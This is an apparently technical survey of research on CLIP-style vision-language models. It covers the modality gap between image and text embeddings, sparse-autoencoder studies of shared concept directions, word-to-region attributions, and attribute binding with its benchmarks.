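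Using a text embedding in place of an image embedding requires more caution, because shifting it by $g$ moves it to the right region but does not give it the right neighbours. Schrodi and colleagues ranked the neighbours of each class once by its average image embedding and once by its text embedding. For 100 ImageNet classes, the two rankings differed in the order of about half of all pairs, roughly what two random rankings would give. A system trained on image embeddings may therefore need a trained converter, such as the prior in DALL-E 2, to use text embeddings.

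## Whether images and text use the same concept directions

Moving a text embedding across the modality gap puts it among the image embeddings, but not near the right ones. One possible reason is that a concept such as "baseball" has different directions in image and text embeddings. To test this, researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on both kinds of embedding and check which of the learned directions, called atoms, are active for each kind. An atom is unimodal if it is active for only one kind and bimodal if it is active for both.

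The findings of three studies seem to conflict. One found that almost all atoms are unimodal, another that bimodal atoms account for the match between images and text, and a third that CLIP represents the same concept in different directions for images and text.

### Most atoms respond to one kind of input

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings of COCO images and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They gave each atom $i$ a modality score,

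$$m_i=\frac{\bar z_i^{\,\text{img}}}{\bar z_i^{\,\text{img}}+\bar z_i^{\,\text{txt}}},$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the atom's average activation. A score of 1 means that the atom is active only for images, and 0 that it is active only for text. In all four models the scores piled up at the two extremes, with far fewer atoms near one half. Atoms with extreme scores also accounted for almost all of the total activation.

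However, the directions of many of these atoms are little better than guessing at telling images from text, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested how well an embedding's position along each atom's direction predicts whether it came from an image or a text. The prediction should be right almost every time for an atom that lies along the gap, and only half the time for one perpendicular to it. The most heavily used atoms tended to predict well.

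An atom can be nearly perpendicular to the gap and still unimodal, because an SAE keeps only the highest scores, so a small difference between images and text can determine whether the atom is active. Suppose a "dog" atom scores 0.30 for photographs of dogs and 0.24 for captions about dogs, and needs 0.27 to stay active. It is then active only for the photographs, and a different atom has to represent the captions.

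To find atoms that work together across the gap, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a bridge score for every pair:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\,z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The bridge score multiplies the average product of atom $i$'s activation for an image and atom $j$'s activation for the matching caption by the cosine similarity of the two atoms' directions. For example, suppose the first two of four image-caption pairs show surfboards. Atom 1 has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the images and 0 for every caption, while atom 2 has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the captions and 0 for every image. Their modality scores are 1 and 0, so both are unimodal. The average product of their activations is 1, so if their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the bridge score is 0.6. The score would be zero if atom 2 responded to captions about kitchens instead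 of surfboards, or if the two directions were perpendicular.

An embedding is roughly a weighted sum of atoms, so the similarity of an image and its caption is a sum over pairs of atoms, and the bridge score $B_{ij}$ is the average contribution of one pair. In CLIP and the other models, the highest scores often connected one image atom with several text atoms, such as an atom for surfboards with a cluster of related descriptions. However, a high score does not prove that two atoms share a concept, because atoms that are active for every image and every caption could also score highly, even though they would not help distinguish the right caption from a wrong one.

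These results would mean little if every training run produced different atoms. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained five SAEs with 4,096 atoms each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, starting from different random weights. They paired the atoms $d_i$ of one run with the atoms $d'_{\pi(i)}$ of another in the way that gives the highest average similarity:

$$S=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)} ,$$

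where $c$ is the number of atoms. This stability was only 0.16 over all atoms but 0.92 over the 512 most used, which accounted for about 99 percent of the total activation. The most used atoms also stayed much the same when the training data ranged from five images per text to five texts per image. Typical examples respond to "red" or "two women". Rarely used atoms can have a clear meaning too, such as yaks, but another run may not find them.

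### A penalty that favours shared atoms

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, so an SAE may miss shared concepts even if CLIP has them. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, choose among these dictionaries with what they call the Iso-Energy assumption. If atom $k$ represents a concept that images and text share, its energy, meaning its average squared activation, should be the same for both:

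$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_k^2\mid\text{image}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[z_k^2\mid\text{text}\big].$$

Equal energy alone would not guarantee a shared meaning, since an atom that responds to photographs of dogs and captions about cars could satisfy it. The penalty that Dhimoïla and colleagues add to the training loss is stricter, because it compares each image with its own caption:

$$L=L_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_i^{\text{img}},\,z_i^{\text{txt}}\big).$$

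Here $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch, and $z_i$ lists the activations of all atoms for one image or caption. The loss falls when matching pairs activate the same atoms in similar proportions. The weight $\beta$ has to be about 0.0001. Smaller values had almost no effect, and values above 0.001 produced atoms that were active for every input. Such atoms lower the loss without representing anything.

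The first test of the penalty used synthetic embeddings whose true atoms were known. When images and text used nearly the same directions, an ordinary SAE recovered the true activation patterns poorly, with an average similarity of 0.29. Adding the penalty raised this to 0.52. When the directions were clearly different, the two SAEs did about equally well (0.83 without the penalty and 0.81 with it). The penalty therefore did not create false shared atoms, but it only partly recovered the real ones.

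For real embeddings, Dhimoïla and colleagues used an SAE based on matching pursuit. It picks the atom that best fits the embedding, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on what remains until it has picked 20 atoms. They trained it on a million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, with and without the penalty. Each cell in the table gives the result without the penalty, then with it. The ratio $\rho$ divides the total bridge score of pairs with at least one bimodal atom by that of pairs with two unimodal atoms. The last column shows how many percentage points recall drops after removing all unimodal atoms. Recall is how often the right partner ranks first among 256 candidates.

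| Model | Variance explained (percent) | $\rho$ | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.9 / 83.7 | 0.33 / 4.23 | 22.4 / 12.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.3 / 78.7 | 1.57 / 4.09 | 3.9 / 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 75.4 / 74.2 | 4.07 / 16.02 | 3.7 / 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5 / 74.7 | 8.74 / 16.58 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 78.8 / 78.4 | 1.37 / 2.18 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 88.4 / 88.5 | 0.71 / 1.48 | 0.7 / −0.6 |

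With the penalty, bimodal atoms took part in most of the match between images and text in every model. In the figures Dhimoïla and colleagues report, $\rho$ rose more than tenfold only for CLIP's ViT-B/32, though they describe a rise of that size across models. In four of the six models, $\rho$ was already above 1 without the penalty. CLIP's ViT-B/32 was also the only model in which removing the unimodal atoms still lowered recall substantially after the penalty was added, by 12.5 points.

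The type of SAE affects $\rho$ as much as the penalty does. For ViT-B/32 without the penalty, $\rho$ was 0.33 with matching pursuit, 0.97 with the type Papadimitriou and colleagues used, and 1.98 with TopK. With eight times as many atoms and 50 active per embedding, Papadimitriou and colleagues' type reached 2.71 without the penalty, about the same as matching pursuit with it (2.69). The penalty didn't make the dictionary more reproducible, although the Iso-Energy assumption was meant to narrow the choice of solutions. The average distance between dictionaries from different training runs rose from 0.15 to 0.22 when the penalty was added.

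### Removing the unimodal atoms

If unimodal atoms cause the modality gap, rebuilding each embedding from its bimodal atoms alone should close it. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared this with a simpler correction, subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding. The table shows the average change over the six models. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the image embeddings would have to move for their whole distribution to match that of the text embeddings, so it can stay large even when the averages coincide. Both distances are for LAION, and changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

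| Change to the embeddings | Distance between averages | Wasserstein distance | Recall, LAION | Recall, COCO | Zero-shot, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unimodal atoms | −0.72 | −0.26 | −2.6 | −5.2 | +0.7 |
| Subtract the averages | −0.76 | −0.09 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 |

Removing the unimodal atoms brought the image and text distributions closer together, but subtracting the averages gave better accuracy on every test. On new data, removing the atoms reduced the distance more. In ViT-L/14, subtracting averages computed on LAION reduced the distance between COCO images and captions from 0.81 to 0.38, while removing the atoms reduced it to 0.19.

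Recall on COCO fell by 3 to 10 points in all six models after the removal, although the study's abstract describes the removal as harmless. These figures use embeddings that the SAE rebuilt from 20 atoms. For ViT-B/32, this rebuilding reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 60 to 35 percent before any atoms were removed. An atom that appears unnecessary at 35 percent might contribute to the accuracy lost in rebuilding.

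Much of what the unimodal atoms encode is the average offset. The most energetic text-only atoms were slight variations on one constant vector. They had nearly the same direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.96) and were never active together, but one of them was active for about half of all inputs, roughly the share that were texts. The remaining unimodal atoms are weaker and more specific, and include some that respond to badly cropped pictures and others that respond to captions listing names.

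### Turning a ruby into a sapphire

People sometimes search for an image by adding a text embedding to an image embedding. Starting from a photograph of a ruby and the text "is not red but blue", the sum should lead to a sapphire. But the text embedding also contains the offset that all texts share, so the sum lands in a region where there are few images. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore add only the text's bimodal atoms:

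$$q=\hat x_{\text{ruby}}+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{bimodal}} z_k^{\text{txt}}\,d_k ,$$

where $\hat x_{\text{ruby}}$ is the photograph's embedding as rebuilt by the SAE.

They tested this on FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photographs with descriptions of how a second garment differs from the first. To check whether the queries resembled real image embeddings, they tried to tell the two apart by each one's distance to its tenth-nearest image. This worked 86 to 99 percent of the time with ordinary addition, depending on the model, and 61 to 77 percent of the time with bimodal atoms, where 50 percent would be no better than guessing.

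The search results hardly changed. Recall, averaged over the top 10 and top 50 results, rose from 68.1 to 68.3 percent for CLIP's ViT-B/32, and the largest gain was 1.8 points, for SigLIP. Such small gains would be expected if the text's offset shifts the scores of all candidate images by similar amounts. Restricting the sum to bimodal atoms should matter more when another model, such as an image generator, needs an input that looks like an image embedding. The experiment does not show whether subtracting the average text embedding would work as well. The wording of the edit may also be a problem. CLIP's text encoder largely ignores "not", so "not red" could add red instead of removing it.

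### One concept, two directions

A single shared dictionary assumes that each concept has one direction. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Concept, Different Directions* by training one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. They then measured how strongly the activation of each image atom correlates with that of each text atom over matching COCO pairs. A high correlation suggests that the two atoms represent the same concept.

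An image atom and a text atom that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. For a pair that responded to policemen, the distance was 0.50. Pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer together, but even those above 0.8 were not concentrated near a distance of zero. This held for smaller and larger versions of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch in direction cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

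Still, the two baseball directions are closely related. Their cosine similarity of 0.58 is far higher than chance would produce, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

The mismatch explains why an SAE trained only for reconstruction splits a concept in two. Let $\phi$ be the image direction, $\psi$ the text direction and $r=\phi\cdot\psi$ their cosine similarity. If one atom has to serve both, the best choice lies halfway between them, and it leaves a share of

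$$\frac{1-r}{2}$$

of each direction's squared length unexplained. For baseball that is 21 percent. Two separate atoms leave nothing unexplained. They also cost nothing in sparsity, because the limit applies to the number of atoms active for one input, and an image or a caption needs only one of the two. If the dictionary is too small to hold every direction twice, the SAE has to merge some. It then tends to merge directions that are close together, even when they belong to different concepts.

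A penalty can force the two halves into one shared atom, but it makes reconstruction worse. Lee and colleagues analyse a simplified version of Dhimoïla and colleagues' loss with a single concept. The shared atom gives the lower loss once the weight of the penalty exceeds $2(1-r)/(1+r)$, or 0.53 for the baseball pair. This threshold can't be used directly as a value of $\beta$, because the original penalty first rescales the activations.

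Lee and colleagues' alternative is to keep the separate SAEs and match their atoms afterwards. An algorithm pairs each image atom with one text atom so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and the text atoms are then renumbered to match. No direction changes. They compared the methods on CLIP's ViT-B/32 with the same total number of parameters, training on the captioned images of CC3M. Retrieval and classification here compare the lists of atom activations instead of the embeddings, and accuracies are in percent:

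| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption first (COCO) | Right image first (COCO) | Zero-shot, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| With the Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| With a group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

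The group-sparse penalty, from a separate study by Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, is lower when an image and its caption share active atoms than when they use different ones. It gave slightly better zero-shot accuracy than matching but increased the reconstruction error by 17 percent. Matching more than doubled the retrieval scores and also worked better for steering. When Lee and colleagues added an atom's direction to an image embedding, the nearest images more often contained the intended object.

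All of these accuracies are low compared with the 60 percent that ViT-B/32's original embeddings reach on ImageNet. The advantage of separate SAEs shrinks in a stronger model. With OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, matching separate SAEs ranked the right caption first 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for one ordinary SAE, and gave lower zero-shot accuracy, at 42.4 percent compared with 50.9 percent. Similarly, Dhimoïla and colleagues found mostly bimodal links in that model with an ordinary SAE. CLIP's ViT-B/32, on which much of this research relies, may therefore be an unusually difficult case.

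### How far the findings agree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a shared concept:

| Study | A shared concept is | SAE | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | One atom with similar average activation for images and text | BatchTopK | COCO |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | One atom with 5 to 95 percent of its energy from images | Matching pursuit | LAION-400M |
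| Lee and colleagues | Two atoms, from separate SAEs, that are active for the same pairs | TopK | COCO and CC3M |

The range from 5 to 95 percent is wide. Energy uses squared activations, so an atom that is active equally often for images and captions but four times as strongly for images has 94 percent of its energy from images. It counts as bimodal because it falls within this range, but its modality score in Papadimitriou and colleagues' study would be 0.8. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the exact limits have little effect on their results, since most atoms lie near 0, 50 or 100 percent.

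The three studies could therefore describe the same concept differently. In a shared SAE, Lee and colleagues' two baseball atoms would be two unimodal atoms with a high bridge score. A strong enough penalty would merge them into one bimodal atom that points halfway between them. Images and text may therefore use different but related directions for a concept, whether the SAE finds one bimodal atom or two unimodal atoms.

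The variance lost to the penalty gives a rough idea of how different the directions are. If the shared concepts made up most of each embedding and were all as far apart as the baseball pair, merging them should lose close to 21 percent of the variance. Dhimoïla and colleagues' penalty reduced the explained variance by at most 2.2 percentage points. Either the penalty merged relatively few concepts, or most of those it merged had closer directions. Merging atoms also frees space in the dictionary for other concepts, which would hide some of the lost variance.

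The studies disagree more directly on whether the penalty helps. In Lee and colleagues' test, it slightly lowered retrieval and classification performance. But they compared lists of activations, which match only if an image and its caption use the same atoms. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared rebuilt embeddings, which can be similar even if the atoms differ. The two studies also used different SAE types and different training data.

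Another open question is how much of the 55-degree angle comes from the modality gap. Suppose each baseball atom has a part that images and text share and a part along the gap, which points one way for images and the opposite way for text. If the gap accounts for a share $s$ of each atom's squared length, the cosine similarity of the two atoms is

$$(1-s)-s=1-2s .$$

A similarity of 0.58 then requires only $s=0.21$. Removing the gap direction from both atoms would make them identical, so "baseball" would have a single direction for both images and text. Lee and colleagues do not report testing this. Their SAEs include bias terms that can absorb an average offset, so the atoms may already contain little of that offset.

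The proof that a gap between image and text embeddings implies different concept directions assumes that an embedding consists only of concepts present in both the image and the text. If image and text embeddings also contained different constant offsets, they could lie apart while sharing every concept direction.

Other evidence suggests that the offset is not the whole explanation. Many of Papadimitriou and colleagues' unimodal atoms were nearly perpendicular to the gap, so removing it would barely change their directions. Subtracting the averages also barely reduced the Wasserstein distance between images and text. Some of the angle may instead be an artefact of training. Even two SAEs trained on the same embeddings disagree about rarely used atoms, so a fair baseline would be the distance between matched atoms from two image SAEs. Similarity statistics alone can't show whether images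 and text use the same directions, because Dhimoïla and colleagues' two synthetic datasets both had similarities like CLIP's, although only one was built with the same directions for both.

### Shared atoms with separate directions

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) requires images and text to use the same atoms, but an atom can have one direction for images and another for text. It applies this to CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO. For each captioned image, it adds up the scores that the three encoders give to every atom and keeps the atoms with the highest totals. Only these atoms can be active for any of the three encoders. Each encoder has its own decoder, and an additional loss trains the activations from one encoder to reconstruct the embedding from another.

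One test of whether an atom means the same thing in two encoders compares the labels of the 50 test images that activate it most in each. Each label has a count in both sets, and the overlap is the sum of the smaller counts divided by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if one set has 40 dogs and 10 balls and the other has 30 dogs and 20 balls, the overlap is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67. The overlap averaged 0.80 for SPARC. When each encoder chose its own atoms, it averaged 0.26 with the additional loss and 0.17 without it.

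A high overlap is partly a result of the method, because the same photograph activates the same atoms in every encoder. A more independent test used class names to locate objects in the features of DINO, which was trained without text. The located regions overlapped the true ones by 14.3 percent, close to the 15.7 percent from comparing CLIP's own image and text embeddings, so the shared atoms carry some meaning between encoders.

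Forcing the encoders to share atoms made reconstruction worse, even with separate directions for each encoder. The variance explained fell from 73.2 to 66.3 percent for CLIP's image embeddings and from 87.4 to 72.5 percent for its text embeddings. One likely reason is that a caption leaves out much of what its image shows, so the best atoms for the two are not always the same. With shared atoms, however, activations from an image explained 52.6 percent of the variance in caption embeddings, compared with 34.0 percent when each encoder chose its own atoms.

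### Cleaner image regions

Image and text atoms could also fail to match because the image atoms mix several things. Liao and colleagues addressed this in July 2026 with a structured SAE for Qwen2.5-VL, trained on image patches and text tokens together. It groups patches into regions, based on how much they attend to each other and how close they are in the image, and adds two penalties:

$$L_{\text{es}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}s_{gj}\Big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{gs}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_{gj}.$$

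Here $s_{gj}$ is the square root of the number of patches in region $g$ for which atom $j$ is active, $N$ is the number of atoms and $G$ is the number of regions. The first penalty is larger when an atom spreads over several regions. Before dividing by $N$, it is $2^2=4$ for one atom active on a single patch in each of two regions, but $1+1=2$ if a different atom is active in each region. The second penalty is smaller when one atom covers a whole region than when several atoms split it. For a region of four patches, it is 2 if one atom is active on all four and 4 if a different atom is active on each.

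Both penalties apply only to image patches, yet they also made the atoms' responses to text more consistent with their responses to images. Language models described what activated each atom in images and in text, then judged whether the two descriptions agreed. Agreement rose by 3.1 percent on average, while the SAE still explained over 99 percent of the variance.

This improvement is small and was found inside a language model, where image and text tokens pass through the same layers. CLIP's two encoders share no layers, so the result may not carry over. It still suggests another check on Lee and colleagues' angles. An image atom that responds to both baseball players and the grass around them will differ in direction from a text atom for baseball, even if CLIP represents the sport the same way in images and text.

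## How CLIP matches words to regions and attributes to objects

CLIP's image and text directions for a concept such as "baseball" are not identical, but they are related closely enough for CLIP to match a single concept. A caption usually includes several concepts and indicates which ones belong together. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", red belongs to the cube and blue to the sphere. Representing these pairings is called binding. CLIP compares the whole caption with the image using one number, the similarity of their embeddings, so studying binding starts with finding out what contributes to that number.

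### Which word matches which region

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, divide the similarity among pairs of one word and one image patch. They compare the image $a$ with a black image $r_a$, and the caption $b$ with a meaningless sequence of padding tokens $r_b$. With $g$ for the image encoder and $h$ for the text encoder, the decomposition is

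$$\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)\approx\sum_{p}\sum_{w}u_p\cdot v_w .$$

The vector $u_p$ is the part of the change in the image embedding that comes from patch $p$. To compute it, the method moves from the black image to the real one in 50 small steps, averages how sensitive the embedding is to the patch, and multiplies this by the patch's total change. The vector $v_w$ is the equivalent for word $w$. The sum is close to the original similarity if the black image and the padding have almost no similarity with anything.

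For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the contributions might look like this (invented numbers, with patches added up by region):

| Word | Region with the red cube | Region with the blue sphere |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| "cube" | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| "blue" | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| "sphere" | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The total is 0.22, and every word matches the right region. In COCO photographs, the patch that contributed most for a named object lay inside that object's bounding box 79.0 percent of the time with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, compared with 72.1 percent on Flickr30k and 65.0 percent on a set of captions built from templates. Directly multiplying word and patch vectors gave only 21.4 percent on COCO when the vectors came from the encoders' outputs, and 38.1 percent when they came from an earlier layer.

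How well CLIP matches words to regions depends on the object and the training data. In a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, 92 percent of the positive contributions for "sheep" fell inside the object's bounding box, but only 7 percent of those for "snowboard" did. About half of the clear failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together. Further training on COCO with the ordinary contrastive loss raised that model's accuracy from 63.3 to 83.2 percent.

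Mismatches between words and image regions also tend to lower CLIP's similarity score. When a photograph contained two named objects, the contribution between one object's name and the other's region was negative 65.6 percent of the time. As with the patch maps for attention heads, though, each late-layer vector for a patch or word already contains information from others.

Matching every word to the right region doesn't guarantee that CLIP binds attributes to the right objects. If each word in the table kept its contribution, the wrong caption, "a blue cube and a red sphere", would total 0.22, the same as the right one.

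### Captions as unordered words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether models like CLIP match attributes and relations to the right objects. In their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a model is given a photograph and chooses between a correct caption and one with the same words rearranged, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. CLIP chose correctly 62 percent of the time when the captions exchanged two objects' attributes, and 63 percent when they exchanged the objects in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

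CLIP only approximates a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order entirely. When it had to pick out the original caption presented alongside four shuffled versions, it succeeded 46 percent of the time on COCO and 59 percent on Flickr30k, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

Ordinary retrieval tests had not revealed the weakness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in the test collections, or cut every image into nine pieces and rearranged them, and most of the models they tested still matched images with captions almost as accurately. In a typical collection, a caption's words can identify its image regardless of their order, because only one photograph might show, for example, a horse, grass and a fence.

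The same is true of CLIP's training batches, which rarely contain two captions with the same words in different roles. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how little the loss can then reward binding. In a simplified version with one wrong caption per image, let $\pi$ be the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap, and $\pi'$ the probability that a random caption happens to contain the same words. A model that ignores which attribute belongs to which object loses at most

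$$(\pi+\pi')\log 2$$

plus a term that becomes negligible when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If one wrong caption in 100,000 has the same words as the right one, the first part is about 0.000007. Even a model that consistently attaches colours to the wrong objects pays almost nothing. CLIP compares each image with thousands of wrong captions at once, so the exact figure does not carry over, but the reason for the weak incentive does.

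An obvious remedy is to include many such captions in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, with swapped captions and very similar images in each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71 percent on attributes, 81 percent on relations and 86 percent at picking the original COCO caption. The last score should be treated with caution because, as Lo points out, shuffled captions are ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without using the image. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that gains from this kind of training often don't extend to wrong captions with a slightly different structure.

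### Recovering colours from each embedding

When CLIP chooses the wrong one of two captions, it could be because its embeddings don't encode which attribute belongs to which object, or because its image and text embeddings encode this differently. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used linear probes to distinguish these explanations in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. For each kind of object, they trained one probe on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. A probe for cubes, for example, had to predict the cube's colour in a scene that also contained a different kind of object.

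They used computer-generated scenes, for which every combination is available. CLEVR shows simple coloured shapes, while PUG:SPAR shows animals. In PUG:SPAR an attribute depends on whether the animal is on the left or right, which gives a probe a shortcut. The researchers therefore made a new version, PUG:SPARE, without this link. These are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Choosing between correct and swapped captions | Probe on images | Probe on text | Guessing (probes) |
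|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 51 | 99 | 99 | 25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 12 |

The probes recovered the right attribute almost every time, although CLIP's own comparison of images and text was close to chance. As the number of objects grew, the text probes stayed above 80 percent accuracy, while the image probes fell from about 90 percent with two objects to around 60 percent in scenes with many objects.

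In another test, a classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The other objects share its colour or its shape, so a list of the colours and shapes in the picture would not reveal it. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was over 80 percent accurate with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification with captions did no better than guessing.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from scratch to recognise which attributes were present, without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66 percent for images and 85 percent for text. The image result supports the claim that CLIP's embeddings contain more than a list of attributes. The text result is less convincing, because 85 percent implies that the control still held a good deal of information about which colour belonged to which object. If its embeddings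 had contained only the two colours, a probe could have done little better than guess between them. Text encoders can evidently preserve this information even when they are not trained to.

### Repairing the match with one matrix

If both embeddings contain the binding in different directions, a linear map might bring them together. Koishigarina and colleagues keep both encoders frozen and replace the similarity $x\cdot y$ of an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $y$ with

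$$x\cdot Ay .$$

The matrix $A$ starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it using captions whose attributes have been swapped. It has about 590,000 weights for embeddings of 768 numbers. The stored image embeddings don't change, so an existing image search index still works.

This method, LABCLIP, raised accuracy at choosing the right caption to 95 percent on CLEVR, 97 on PUG:SPAR and 94 on PUG:SPARE. The weights of the image and text probes also became more alike. Their cosine similarity rose from between 0.09 and 0.20, far below the 0.58 between the two "baseball" directions, to between 0.65 and 0.78.

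The gains on real photographs were smaller for attributes. SugarCrepe, one of the benchmarks below, uses wrong captions that read naturally. The last column shows how often the right image ranked first for a COCO caption. All scores are in percent, for ViT-B/32:

| Model | ARO, attributes | ARO, relations | SugarCrepe, swaps | COCO search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63 | 63 | 62 | 30 |
| LABCLIP, trained on COCO | 69 | 82 | 74 | 41 |
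| LABCLIP, trained on CC3M | 68 | 78 | 68 | 34 |
| NegCLIP | 71 | 81 | 75 | 41 |

With a single matrix, LABCLIP nearly matched NegCLIP, which retrains all of CLIP's 151 million weights. But part of the gain may not come from better binding. Image embeddings share an average $m$, so the new score includes a term $m\cdot Ay$ that depends only on the caption. The matrix can use this term to favour plausible captions, such as "a horse eating grass" over "grass eating a horse". That preference cannot explain the results on the synthetic scenes, where both captions are equally plausible. LABCLIP also lost some accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR, whose images mostly show one object.

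### How far the probe results reach

High probe accuracy does not show that CLIP itself uses the information, and two objects are an easy case. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an encoder's features reduce uncertainty about which coloured shapes are in a picture. With 18 objects per picture, DINOv2's class token removed 48.5 percent of the uncertainty with the best probe, but only 14.3 percent with a linear one. The full set of patch tokens removed 92.2 percent.

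Huang and colleagues combined the class token of CLIP's ViT-L/14 with the average of its patch tokens. After they subtracted what the colours and shapes alone could explain, these features resolved 47.7 percent on synthetic scenes and 40 to 46 percent on photographs from Visual Genome. So a single vector for the whole image holds some binding information, but much less than the near-perfect probe results on two-object scenes suggest.

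*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), by the researchers behind LABCLIP, examines where their probes found the information. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all scenes containing a given object, such as a red cube, to get a vector for it. A scene's embedding was roughly the sum of its objects' vectors. Subtracting these vectors reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying the objects from 96 to 1 percent for images and from 100 to 4 percent for text. Subtracting the vectors of other objects had little effect.

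The remaining difficulty is how CLIP builds the vector for a red cube from "red" and "cube". Adding the concepts cannot work, because the sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. If red is 2, blue is 3, cube is 5 and sphere is 7, a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere adds up to 17, and so does a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. Multiplying colour by shape within each object before adding distinguishes the two scenes, giving 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31 for the first and 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29 for the second.

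Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene. For combinations absent from training, the predictions usually preserved the individual concepts, but predicted image embeddings identified the right objects at most 20 percent of the time. CLIP seems to have learned many combinations separately instead of learning a general rule. A linear repair may therefore fail on unfamiliar combinations. Koishigarina and colleagues did not set out to test this.

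This limit is not inherent to having two separate encoders. When Uselis and colleagues trained such models from scratch on synthetic scenes with enough combinations, the models recognised new combinations almost perfectly, and a multiplicative model fit their embeddings well. Lo shows mathematically that the requirements for an ideal CLIP-type space, including binding, can be satisfied together as he formulates them, although *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that no such space can meet them all.

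CLIP's text embeddings are also far enough apart to allow better matching of attributes to objects. Lo found that in ViT-L/14, the embeddings of captions with swapped colours were separated by an average Euclidean distance of 0.29, a cosine similarity of about 0.96. An image's cosine similarity to the right caption could therefore exceed its similarity to the wrong one by up to 0.29, which is more than enough for a confident choice.

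### Benchmarks with nearly identical images

Many benchmarks pair each caption with a separate photograph, so the images differ in much more than the binding. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) contains 1,776 pairs, each made up of a generated image and an edited version that differs in one respect, such as an object's colour. On average, 8 percent of the pixels differ within a pair, compared with about 97 percent in several older benchmarks.

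The table gives the percentage of items solved. SugarCrepe only requires choosing between two captions. The other benchmarks give credit only when a model matches two images and two captions correctly in both directions. In Winoground, both captions contain the same words. ColorSwap exchanges colours, and BiVLC adds a generated image for each wrong caption.

| Encoder | CompoSET | Winoground | ColorSwap | BiVLC | SugarCrepe |
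|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| NegCLIP | 7.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 83.4 |
| DreamLIP ViT-B/16 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 61.0 | 53.9 | 81.5 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 13.9 | 15.2 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 84.3 |

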